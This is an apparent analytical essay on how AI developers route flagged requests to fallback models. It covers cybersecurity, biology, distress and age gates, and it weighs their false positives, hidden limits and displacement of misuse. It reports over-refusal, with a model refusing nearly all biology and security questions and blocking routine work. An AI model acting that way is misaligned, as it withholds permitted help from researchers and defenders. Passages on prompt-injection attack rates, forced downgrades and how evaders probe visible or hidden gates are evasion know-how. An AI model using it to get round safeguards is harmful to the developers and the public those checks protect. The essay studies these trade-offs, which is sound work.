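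OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) separates access from authority. A valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there. The same distinction applies to trusted access. OpenAI warns developers that approval to use a cyber model does not configure their tools or set the limits of the job, so they have to enforce file and network boundaries separately. A safe switch to another model would therefore pause the agent, revoke any credentials the rest of the task does not need, and check what the agent has already done before the new model continues.

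*False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) used logged runs to estimate what would happen if a system handed a task to a fallback model when the first model failed to report a planted instruction. The same attack raised or lowered the estimated harm depending on which fallback took over. The calculation assumed that the fallback started fresh before the first model had acted, so it leaves out harm that a late switch can't undo.

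Bhatti and Vaddina also considered routers that choose a model before any tool output exists. On AgentDojo, a set of tests for prompt injection, a perfect router of this kind could reduce harm by at most two percentage points, partly because one of the available models was already almost perfect. Changing the defences around a model had a much larger effect. With the older GPT-4o, one family of attacks caused harm in about 48% of cases, and the strongest defence reduced that to 7%.

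### Routers that choose by price

Many companies also route requests to save money, sending easy ones to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. According to *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), routing is now common in commercial products, and most routers evaluate each request separately. Some routers switch models during a task. In an example from *AgentRouter* (2026), using a small model for four steps of a seven-step document job cuts the cost from $0.42 to $0.18.

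"Summarise my inbox and reply" looks like an easy request, so a router of this kind might choose the cheapest model. That model would then read email from strangers with permission to send replies. If it is worse at resisting planted instructions, choosing it makes harm more likely. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) warns that attackers can deliberately cause such downgrades, and describes the effect of routing on later tool use as "largely unexplored".

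The best recent evidence on ordinary routers comes from Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing*. They ran 38,869 requests through 12 openly available models. Some requests tested usefulness, and others tested security, which included refusing harmful requests, protecting private information and resisting malicious instructions. The models ranked very differently on usefulness and security. Qwen3.5-27B came fourth for usefulness but ninth for security, while a smaller model specialised in security came first for security and ninth for usefulness.

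Zhang and colleagues scored each router on a scale where 0 matches random choice and 100 means a perfect choice every time, taking cost into account. The best existing router overall scored 49.4 on usefulness and 39.1 on security. On requests from unfamiliar sources, its security score fell to 0.3, and several other routers did worse than chance. The most robust existing router scored 19.9.

The study's own router first estimates whether a request is security-sensitive and, if so, gives security more weight. It scored between 46.1 and 49.8 on unfamiliar security requests, depending on the version. But its detector recognised only 74.2% of those requests, compared with 99.6% of security requests from familiar sources, so the router treated about a quarter of the unfamiliar ones as ordinary work. The study used single text requests and models without tools, so it tested how routers handle risky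 wording. Routing requests for an agent with a mailbox and permission to send email would be harder, because the router would also need to account for what the chosen model could do.

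## What does a needless switch cost?

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Even with an average that low, a small group of users could be interrupted often. Suppose that 4% of sessions concern biology or security, and the gate interrupts 95% of those but only 1% of all others. The overall rate is then 4.8%, which fits Anthropic's figure, yet a biologist or a penetration tester would rarely get through a session on Fable 5 alone.

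Those numbers are invented, but outside testing suggests a similar split. The testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*.

The 5% is a share of sessions, so it is not a false-positive rate either. A *false-positive rate* is the share of safe requests that a gate flags. Anthropic counted each session with a switch once, however many switches it had. If every session had ten requests and flags fell at random, a 5% session rate would mean that the gate flagged about 0.5% of requests. Anthropic's count also includes correct flags, though these are probably a small part of it because dangerous requests are rare. In the worked example, only 1 flag in 212 was correct.

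### How Anthropic narrowed its biology gate

Biologists were affected most at first, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a gate that blocked almost every biology query, even as it promoted the model as a tool for drug discovery. According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, news that questions about biological and chemical research would go to an older model drew a swift backlash from AI researchers.

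Anthropic's reason was that helpful and harmful biology can look the same. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the germ it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone planning a weapon can present the work as such research. Building a more precise gate would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months, and Anthropic preferred to release the model with a crude one.

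This argument is reasonable even from a biologist's point of view. If Anthropic had held Fable 5 back, she would have kept using Opus 4.8, the model the gate sent her to anyway. The wide gate left her worse off only compared with a better gate, so her loss grew with every week Anthropic took to build one.

Revising the classifier took about two months. Anthropic first rewrote its *constitution*, the rules for which content to flag and which to allow, and described harmless uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then generated new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally flagged harmful content and research with both harmful and harmless uses. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that in its own tests, biology fallbacks had dropped by about 85% across its products.

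The announcement gives no miss rate for the new classifier, so outsiders can't tell whether it also misses dangerous requests more often. It is also unclear what the 85% measures. In August, Anthropic applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, applies it only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the later description is right, all biology-related fallbacks together probably fell by less than 85%, because research requests still switched.

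Anthropic also defines a false positive more narrowly than a biologist might. It counts a flag as false only if the request falls outside the topics the classifier is meant to cover, which include virology, toxicology and molecular design. If a vaccine researcher asks a harmless question about growing a virus and is switched to Opus 5, the classifier has worked as intended, even though the switch was needless in the sense used here. A gate could therefore have no false positives by Anthropic's definition and still divert every vaccine researcher who used it.

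In August, Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, though its own scientists did not have this problem. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, the company reported results from a mixture of Mythos and Opus models and acknowledged that its most capable model still blocked life-science research tasks for everyone else.

Since then, better classifiers have helped ordinary users, but professionals have had to wait for trusted access. Fable 5.1 still sent life-science research and development requests to Opus models. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it announced that it had enrolled the first participants in a verification programme for life scientists, which it runs with the US government. By November, researchers could apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through the programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

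The table sets out the reductions that Anthropic has reported for both biology and cybersecurity. All of them come from its own measurements.

| Change | Biology | Cybersecurity | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026, new biology classifier | About 85% fewer fallbacks | No change reported | Fable 5 at launch |
| September 2026, Fable 5.1 | August classifier kept | About 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session | Previous cyber safeguards on Fable 5 |
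| November 2026, Fable 5.2 | About 40% fewer blocks | About 60% fewer blocks | Fable 5.1 |

If these reductions can be multiplied, biology switches are down to about 9% of their level at launch, and cybersecurity switches to about 16% of their level before September. These percentages are rough because Anthropic measured the changes on different products. They also don't give an absolute rate. A 60% drop could take a security engineer from ten interruptions a session to four, or from one every two sessions to one every five.

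Part of the drop in cybersecurity flags came from a change of policy. Anthropic now allows Fable 5.1 to search for software flaws, which the earlier gate often prevented, though the model still passes penetration testing, exploit writing and the scanning of compiled programs to Opus. Permitting that whole activity would reduce the number of flags even if the classifier got no better at telling attackers from defenders. Some of the drop may also have reversed an increase in July, when the classifier that Anthropic trained after the Amazon report began to interrupt more routine coding.

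### Codex users in February 2026

OpenAI's early gate for GPT-5.3-Codex also caused needless switches, and users had more trouble noticing them. OpenAI warned developers that its monitors might occasionally flag legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity. It asked users who were wrongly rerouted to report the mistake through a feedback command. Its safety page gives no count of these mistakes.

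*GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a Hacker News post, may describe a needless switch. A subscriber had been working with GPT-5.3-Codex since the morning of 12 February when the model became much slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. They later wrote that the problem had come back despite an identity check with OpenAI. One account's log can't show how many people OpenAI switched that day. It also can't show whether the classifier had misjudged the work or some other fault had flagged the account.

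Complaints continued after February. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* collects reports that developers filed on the tool's GitHub repository. In April, one person received a cyber-risk flag while preparing a machine-learning model for a competition, and another while tidying the interface of a video downloader that used their own browser cookies. OpenAI staff replied to one such report that it would help them tune the classifier. Vaughan (2026) lists more cases from the GPT-5.6 period, including a user who called the Codex app "operationally unusable" for defensive security work.

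Reports like these can't establish how often needless switches happen, since people who get good service rarely report it. They are more useful for identifying what causes classifier errors. For example, cookies, logins and network code appear in attacks but also in almost any ordinary web application.

The harm from each mistake also depends on how long it lasts. A wrongly flagged cookie file might lead to one slightly worse answer under a gate that acts on single requests, but it might do far more harm under account-level measures like OpenAI's in February.

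### Why long tasks suffer more

Many people now give models jobs that run for hours. Heloir Yan, in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argues that a switch in 5% of sessions is comfortable for questions and answers but means something different for an eight-hour autonomous job. If a gate flags 0.5% of steps at random, the chance of at least one switch is about 5% in a ten-step conversation, 39% in a 100-step job, and 78% in a 300-step job.

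A switch also affects the steps that follow it. If the fallback model keeps the conversation until the job ends, it will carry out on average about 48% of the steps in a 300-step job, even if the gate flags only one step in 200. This figure assumes that flags fall at random. Real flags cluster in jobs that touch on security or biology, so the fallback model's share would be higher in those jobs and lower in most other long jobs.

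*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports results from Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents. The exam's evaluators found that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and that the system often switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. The pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 finished by itself and 17.6% for tasks that Opus 4.8 took over.

Some of that five-point gap could arise because the diverted tasks were harder, but this seems unlikely to explain all of it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about the same on the tasks Fable 5 had finished alone (23.8%) as on the full set (24.0%). So the switch itself probably lowered Fable 5's score. It moved Fable 5 from roughly level with GPT-5.5 to two points behind it.

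A switch can also add to the bill. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, a guide to the institute's software for testing models, Anthropic charges for an attempt the gate stops partway through an answer, but charges for one stopped before any output only in some categories, including biology. A biologist may therefore pay for Fable 5 to read a long document, receive no output, and then pay Opus 5's rate for the answer.

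### Benchmark scores that belong to two models

Needless switches also make a model hard to evaluate. Benchmark questions are mostly harmless, but they often concern the subjects that a gate covers, so they can trigger a switch. An evaluator then has to choose between measuring Fable 5 itself and measuring what a customer of Fable 5 receives.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how several organisations approached testing Fable 5 in June. Artificial Analysis, which publishes a widely used index of model ability, counted Opus 4.8's fallback answers towards Fable 5's score. About 8% of its tasks fell back, mostly science questions, and Fable 5 still came first. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one with fallback and one with every refusal counted as a failure. ARC Prize, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations because it did not want Anthropic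 to retain its private questions for 30 days.

Fallback hardly changed Fable 5's score on Vals AI's overall index, which was 75.14% with fallback and 74.92% without. The difference was much larger on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Fable 5 ranked second with fallback, at 93.18%, and 94th without it, at 55.56%.

The gap of about 38 points comes from questions that the gate stopped and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so the gate must have flagged more than a third of an academic exam. This is strong evidence that the science gate was wide in June. It is equally strong evidence for fallback over refusal, because Opus 4.8 recovered most of the points lost to the gate. The score without fallback would probably be higher today, after the August update.

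The gate flagged every task on ProgramBench, a programming test, so a score reported for Fable 5 would really have been Opus 4.8's. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, gives Mythos 5 between 84% and 93% on this test and Opus 4.8 between 79% and 88%. He would have liked Anthropic to publish, beside each benchmark score, the share of tasks that triggered a safeguard. That figure would be easy to produce and would let readers judge how much of a score belongs to each model.

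Anthropic has published a few direct comparisons between gated and ungated versions of a model. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on programming work, it reports 55.8% for the gated Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for the ungated Mythos 5.1. Opus 5, a cheaper model, scored 52.3%, so the gate removed more than half of the lead over Opus 5 that customers were paying for. For the next version, Anthropic reports a much smaller loss on a related test of scientific work, with 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. That 0.7-point gap could easily be chance, since Anthropic gave a standard error of around four points per model when it ran the same test for Fable 5.1.

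Scoring rules can make a model appear to improve when it hasn't. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, up from 17.1% for Fable 5. But Fable 5 received a zero on any task where its safeguards intervened, while an Opus model completed such tasks for Fable 5.1. Some of the increase may come from this difference in scoring. Estimating how much would require knowing how often the safeguards intervened.

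A careless evaluator can make a similar mistake. According to UK AISI, a refusal typically scores zero, so it looks the same as a failure at the task. The institute's software can stop with an error when a model refuses. It also records which model produced each answer, including on later turns that go straight to the fallback model without a new flag. In June, Claude Code logged each switch in a separate entry and did not mark the answer text, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

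### Should the developer tell the user?

An evaluator with the right logs can at least tell the two models apart. For about two days in June, that was impossible for one type of request, because Fable 5 limited its help with frontier model development without telling the user. Anthropic had described this safeguard in the system card, but users could not tell when it was being applied. In the launch post, Anthropic promised to tell users about every switch in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, but did not mention frontier model development.

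Anthropic said in the system card that it worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. The gate was supposed to cover a narrow set of tasks, such as building systems for a large model's initial training or designing specialised chips. On 11 June, Anthropic replaced the hidden limit with a switch to an Opus model, and its apps notify users of the switch.

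Secrecy has an advantage, because a visible switch shows an evader which wording failed. If the system hides its intervention, the evader has to judge each answer on its merits. That takes little time for a short program, which the evader can simply run. It could take days for advice on how to train a large model, because the flaw may show up only after an expensive training run. Hidden limits therefore slow evaders most in fields where answers are hard to check, such as frontier model development.

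An honest user faces the same delay. A university researcher who gets deliberately weakened advice may also lose days to a failed training run and blame the method or themselves. If the researcher had known about the switch, they could have asked a colleague, tried another developer's model or applied for an exemption. Honest users also far outnumber dangerous ones, and in the worked example a hidden gate would mislead about 210 of them for every dangerous user.

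Hidden limits also damage trust among users the gate never flags. Once users know that a model's answers may be secretly limited, they can't tell an ordinary bad answer from an intervention. Rerouted users can also mistake an intervention for an ordinary problem. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user found the new model about three times slower than its predecessor and guessed that heavy traffic was the cause. That may well have been right, but a rerouted user could have drawn the same conclusion.

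The developer also loses information when the switch is hidden. OpenAI relied on wrongly rerouted users to report the error, but users can't report a switch they don't notice. A hidden gate with a high rate of false alarms might look excellent to its developer because nobody complains.

Secrecy is also hard to keep. The Codex subscriber identified GPT-5.2 just by noticing a change in speed and checking the logs, and someone determined to evade the gate would check more carefully. Weakening the primary model's own answers is harder to detect than swapping the model, but an evader can still send the same question to several systems and compare the results. People with the strongest motive to look for a hidden limit are the most likely to find it. For a gate that produces this many false alarms, the case for telling the user is much stronger than the case for secrecy.

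An AI company can tell users about a switch without telling them the reason for it. When a fallback model answers through Anthropic's API, the response identifies both models but, as UK AISI notes, omits the category that triggered the flag. This withholds a useful clue from people trying to evade the gate, but it also leaves honest developers guessing whether a mention of a virus or a password in the code triggered the flag. Requests that end in a refusal usually do come with a category.

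### Slower security work and research

The most serious harm from a needless switch may fall on people who never use the model. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* claims that models like GPT-5.3-Codex can dramatically strengthen defence by helping people find and repair flaws faster. If the gate sends a defender to a weaker model and she finds a flaw two days later as a result, everyone who runs the affected software is exposed for two more days.

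The total loss is the number of needless switches multiplied by the average value of the help each one removes. That value depends on the gap between the primary and fallback models, which also determines how much risk a correct switch removes. A gate for dual-use work therefore tends to deprive defenders of the most help on the tasks where it reduces risk the most. If the two models are equally good at a task, switching between them neither loses help nor reduces risk.

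Some skills matter more to attackers than to defenders, however, and a developer can route requests accordingly. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 trailed Mythos 5 by about 18 points at finding crashes in open-source software, but by about 80 points at building a working attack on Firefox. Defenders can often repair a flaw without a working exploit. Letting Fable 5.1 search for flaws while still diverting requests for exploits therefore gives defenders the help they use most and withholds the help that would benefit attackers most. Some defenders would still be worse off, because they need a working exploit to confirm that a repair holds.

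The closest measurement for biology comes from blind comparisons of molecular biology hypotheses. Anthropic reports that its own scientists preferred hypotheses from Mythos 5 to those from Opus-class models about 80% of the time. This compares a primary model with the kind of model that replaces it, though a preferred hypothesis may still be wrong.

A biologist diverted from Mythos 5 still has an Opus model, so she loses only the difference between the two AI systems. This makes comparisons with unaided work less relevant. In an exercise described in the system card, pairs of biologists and AI specialists used Mythos 5 for 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Expert graders estimated that the same work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI tools. The difference between the two models could be a small part of that saving.

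All these figures measure what a model can do on a test, whereas the harm from lost help would be software flaws that go unrepaired for longer or treatments that arrive later. Researchers could measure some of this harm directly by giving two groups of security engineers the same software, letting the gate interrupt only one group, and comparing how many flaws each had repaired after a month.

Even a small effect would matter because needless switches are so common. In the worked example, the gate's benefit disappeared when each needless switch caused about 0.29 units of harm, which is 0.3% of the harm from a dangerous request that the primary model answers. Benchmark scores alone can't show whether a real gate reduces harm overall.

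## What if the fallback is meant to be more careful instead of less capable?

In September 2025, OpenAI began using routing to protect users in distress rather than to stop attackers. Suppose a widower spends most evenings talking to GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model he has grown fond of, and one night writes that he can't see the point of going on. The reply won't give anyone a dangerous ability, but it could harm him if it affirms that thought or misses his meaning.

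Switching him to a weaker model would be pointless. In the earlier risk formula, hP and hF now stand for the harm each model's reply might do to the person who wrote the message, so the gate helps only if the second model responds to him better at that moment than GPT-4o would have. This is harder to show than a difference in hacking skill, which a developer can test by running both models on the same security flaws. If the second model's reply is sensible but so unlike GPT-4o's that he closes the app, the switch has hurt him even though the gate flagged his message correctly.

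### Which conversations OpenAI rerouted

ChatGPT already had a router that chose between a fast chat model and a slower reasoning model. The distress routing that OpenAI announced on 2 September extended this router. It would send some conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a model like GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had selected. The announcement didn't list those signs. OpenAI says reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate. These properties are useful, but they don't show that a distressed person is better off talking to such a model.

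By the end of the month, the description had broadened. Nick Turley's statement, which Willison reposted, covers "sensitive and emotional topics", which include many conversations without acute distress. Turley describes the second model as either a reasoning model or a GPT-5 model designed to take extra care. Because the router worked message by message, the widower could get one reply from GPT-5 and the next from GPT-4o. ChatGPT would tell him which model was active if he asked, but he would have to suspect a switch to know to ask.

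The second model soon changed as well. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, its fast default model, on 3 October and found that it now handled these conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking. From then on, if a user had chosen automatic selection or a model without long reasoning, the router sent sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant, which replied sooner. Long reasoning was apparently not essential once OpenAI had trained the fast model specifically to recognise and respond to distress.

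### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how common these conversations are and how much the company's models improved. All the figures in the table are OpenAI's own, including the grades from clinicians it recruited.

| Sign in the conversation | Users in a given week | Messages | Fall in undesired responses, live traffic | Fall compared with GPT-4o, graded by clinicians |
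|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 42% |

Among a million weekly users, that would be about 700 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1,500 with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some people show more than one kind of sign, so the rows can't be added together. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change significantly, because small differences in method have a large effect when counting such rare events.

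The headline fall of 65% to 80% compares the October version of GPT-5 with the 15 August version, so it doesn't measure the effect of routing. The clinicians' comparison is more relevant to someone whom the router moved from GPT-4o to the new GPT-5, and it shows a smaller reduction of 39% to 52%. On the difficult conversations in that test, the switch would still leave roughly half to three-fifths of the undesired responses.

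OpenAI counts a response in live traffic as "undesired" if it doesn't fully comply with its written guidelines, so the category can include small lapses as well as dangerous advice. For the clinicians' grades, OpenAI reports only relative falls, so a 52% fall could mean going from 40% of responses to about 19%, or from 4% to about 2%.

#### How far can the grades be trusted?

Psychiatrists and psychologists graded more than 1,800 responses as desirable or undesirable. They agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls fair agreement. This is less impressive than it sounds, because two graders who each picked "desirable" at random for 80% of responses would still agree 68% of the time. Some of the disagreement is probably unavoidable, since clinicians can reasonably differ on whether to mention a helpline immediately or first ask what happened.

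The clinicians who graded the responses came from a network whose members also wrote ideal answers and advised OpenAI on its approach, so they may have been rewarding a style that their own colleagues had recommended. OpenAI doesn't say whether the graders knew which model had written each response.

OpenAI also ran automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each category. The share of acceptable responses rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis and mania, from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance, and from 77% to 91% for self-harm and suicide. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that language models graded the responses in its safety tests. It also reports smaller gains on two self-harm tests, from 87% to 93% on one and from 81% to 89% on the other.

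The largest gains partly reflect how OpenAI chose the test conversations. It built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August model was bound to score poorly. Even a new model that was no better overall would appear to improve greatly if it failed on different conversations. The fall in poor responses in live traffic suggests that much of the improvement is real, although OpenAI had to estimate that too.

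All these tests grade only what a model writes. They don't measure how often the router recognises a person in distress, or how that person reacts when another model takes over mid-conversation. Someone who was willing to confide only in GPT-4o might stop confiding after the switch, even if the new model writes the reply that most clinicians would choose.

### Why GPT-4o users objected

Turley issued his statement because of "strong reactions" from GPT-4o users, who objected that OpenAI had moved them to another model without their consent. OpenAI's plan to override the user's selection supports that complaint. Turley replied that the routing was similar to sending a question that needs extra thought to a reasoning model, and that OpenAI always aims for answers that follow its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave.

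The comparison is weak because someone with a hard mathematics problem mostly wants the right answer and may not care which model finds it, whereas someone who picked GPT-4o for its manner loses that manner when they are routed to another model. A better defence is that a person in crisis may be in no state to judge which model is good for them, and that OpenAI is responsible for what its product tells them. That defence is strongest when a user expresses explicit suicidal intent and much weaker when they are having a sad evening, so it depends on how narrowly the router selects conversations.

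Users also complained that the tone changed mid-conversation. OpenAI replied that each switch is temporary, but switching message by message can make this problem worse. If the router flags three separate messages in a conversation of 20, the user may notice as many as six changes of voice. Keeping the rest of the conversation on the second model after the first flag would mean only one change, though the user would spend longer with a model they hadn't chosen.

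The third complaint was that the router diverted ordinary emotional talk. Some of this is unavoidable. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. It doesn't publish the router's error rates, but it estimates that 0.05% of messages, or 500 in a million, contain signs of suicidal thoughts. A hypothetical router that caught 90% of those and flagged 1% of the rest would switch 450 messages correctly and 9,995 needlessly, so about 1 switch in 23 would be correct.

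If the second model is just as good at ordinary conversation, those needless switches do little harm, which is an advantage over routing to a weaker model. But suppose GPT-4o would have given an undesired response to 40% of the 450 people at risk, and the second model cuts that by 52%. The router then prevents about 94 undesired responses. If the switch spoils even 1% of the needlessly diverted replies, it makes about 100 replies worse. The router could still be well worth having, because a poor answer to someone considering suicide is far more serious than a stiff answer to someone who misses his wife, but an improvement among the people at risk isn't enough on its own to show that it is.

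Resentment could also make the router less effective. The widower means no harm, but if he learns that certain words switch him away from GPT-4o, he may stop using them, which would hide his distress from the system meant to detect it. Clearly telling him about the switch and the reason for it might reduce the resentment, though he could also be upset to learn that software had classified him as unstable.

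OpenAI and users who prefer GPT-4o disagree about what counts as a better answer. OpenAI regards exclusive attachment to a model, at the expense of a person's relationships or obligations, as a sign of risk, and it trains ChatGPT to encourage contact with other people. A user may value GPT-4o because it doesn't keep suggesting this. His preference doesn't prove that he is unhealthily attached or that GPT-4o is good for him.

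### From a safer fallback to a safer default

A fallback chosen because it is more careful can become the product's main model without making the product worse, unlike one chosen because it is less capable. This is largely what happened at OpenAI. After the October update, the company's default model was also the one it preferred for sensitive conversations, so the router changed little for most people. It mattered mainly to people who had deliberately chosen another model, such as GPT-4o, and they were the ones who objected to it.

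OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date, but made no change to the API at that time. The removal ended the argument over temporary switches because it permanently moved every remaining GPT-4o user in ChatGPT to another model. People who had never shown any sign of distress lost the model too.

OpenAI didn't mention distress routing again in its model release notes between October 2025 and August 2026, even to say it had ended. It did introduce *safety summaries*, another way to detect danger that a single message can't show. These are short notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier warning signs. OpenAI points out that a later conversation may look harmless without them. If the widower mentions on Monday that he has a plan to end his life, and on Thursday asks how to give away his dog, the note could change what the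 second question appears to mean. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI also stopped using separate models for quick and long answers on two paid plans. The Decoder adds that the company wanted both kinds of answer to feel as if they came from one model instead of two with different tones. OpenAI did not present the change as a response to the 2025 protests, but it should reduce the kind of abrupt shift that users had complained about.

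The default has changed twice since then. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record that GPT-6 arrived in October, with GPT-6 Sol for most paid plans and GPT-6 Luna for the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. In late November, OpenAI began giving paid users GPT-6.2 Sol. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* describes new protests over the loss of GPT-5.6 on 23 December. The complaints it quotes are mostly about intelligence, nuance and writing, so people can resent losing a model without being emotionally dependent on it.

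### Routing by age

In October 2025, OpenAI also described a long-term plan to predict whether each user is over or under 18 and direct those it identifies as under 18 to a more protected version of ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2025). This gate classifies the user instead of the message, and the protected version can be the same model with stricter rules.

OpenAI made those rules more detailed that December by adding principles for 13- to 17-year-olds to its Model Spec. ChatGPT should refuse to take part in self-harm, sexualised or violent role-play, dangerous activities or attempts to conceal harm. If it detects a credible risk, it should encourage the teenager to involve a parent or another trusted adult. Parents can also link their account to their child's and receive an alert when the system detects acute distress, so that someone can help in ways a model cannot.

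Mistakes last longer with age prediction than with routing individual messages. If the router misreads one sad message from an adult, he gets one reply from another model. If the age predictor classifies him as a teenager, the restrictions apply to everything he asks until somebody corrects the error. A teenager classified as an adult likewise goes without the extra protection until somebody corrects it.

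Outside testing found serious problems even on accounts that parents had linked. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a teen mode in August 2026. It rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, but other protections failed, and some got worse with the new mode.

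The clearest failure was in the alerts. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. If each account had independently had a 50% chance of triggering an alert, the probability of getting none would be below 1 in 4,000. A single fault affecting new accounts could also explain the result, so the test doesn't establish how often alerts fail on older accounts. A parent who links an account today would still be unwise to assume that their child is safe because no alert has arrived.

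The institute published its assessment on 7 October, the day OpenAI began to introduce GPT-6 in ChatGPT, so the results describe earlier models. According to TechRadar, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Sol protects teenagers better in conversations about emotional reliance and disordered eating. But the Montenegrin news site Mondo reports in *ChatGPT dobio novi AI model* that users on the free and Go plans can't use it yet, so teenagers with free accounts have to wait for those improvements.

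### Measuring what happens to people

The institute's test is independent of OpenAI, but it too examines what the product does, not what happens to the people who use it. The outcomes that matter are whether the widower is safe a week later, has spoken to a friend or a doctor, and would confide in ChatGPT again.

A developer that runs a distress router could study whether switching models helps people without withholding help from anyone who currently gets it. People whose messages score just above the router's cut-off are probably very similar to those whose messages score just below it. Outside researchers could ask both groups for permission to follow up, then compare how they were doing some weeks later. If the switched group were doing better, the second model probably helped them. If there were no difference, or the switched group had stopped talking to ChatGPT, high marks from clinicians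 would be a poor reason to keep switching people. The comparison would apply only to borderline messages, so it would provide little evidence about the people in the most obvious danger, for whom the choice of model may matter most.

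## Does blocked misuse move to other models?

An intruder who gets a weaker answer because Fable 5's gate sent him to Opus 4.8 can take his request to a rival developer's model, or to an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. He can also open another account and try Fable 5 again, or wait until a model without a gate can do the job. Criminologists call this kind of movement *displacement*. The risk formula has so far counted only the harm that caught users do through the fallback model, not any harm they go on to do elsewhere.

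In the worked example, the gate catches 95 of 100 dangerous requests and cuts total harm from 10,000 units to 4,300. Suppose each request comes from a different person, and half of the 95 users the gate catches turn to an outside model that does 80 units of harm per request. The five missed requests still cause 500 units. The users who accept the fallback model's answer cause 1,900, and those who leave cause 3,800. Total harm is then 6,200, so the gate reduces harm by 38% instead of 57%.

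| What the 95 caught users do | Harm through the developer's own models | Total harm | Reduction from 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accept the fallback model's answer | 4,300 | 4,300 | 57% |
| Half turn to an outside model that does 80 units | 2,400 | 6,200 | 38% |
| All turn to that outside model | 500 | 8,100 | 19% |
| All find an equal substitute for the primary model | 500 | 10,000 | 0% |

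As people leave, the harm from the developer's own models falls from 4,300 units to 500, while total harm nearly doubles or rises even more. A developer that looks only at its own records would therefore think the gate was working better.

Displacement also affects the choice between routing and refusal. If blocked attackers never moved to other models, refusal would always be safer, because they would get nothing. But an attacker who gets nothing has more reason to look elsewhere than one who gets a passable answer from Opus 4.8. If half the users the gate catches leave for another model after being rerouted, and more than three-quarters would leave after a refusal, refusing does more harm overall. These shares are guesses, but they illustrate a possible advantage of fallback routing that developers rarely mention.

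### Attackers who used several models

The clearest recent case of blocked misuse going ahead anyway is a covert propaganda campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who is now prime minister. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning it, and ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on a campaign with much the same structure. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concludes that the operation had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

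It is less clear what replaced ChatGPT. The user's reports on the wider programme mention Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, but also hundreds of staff, who could have written the plan themselves. The campaign achieved little. None of the YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views, and the user reported that social media platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. OpenAI's refusal did not prevent the campaign but may have made it less effective.

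OpenAI learned of this only because the user came back to have a report edited. A more careful user would have stayed away, and the refusal would have looked completely successful.

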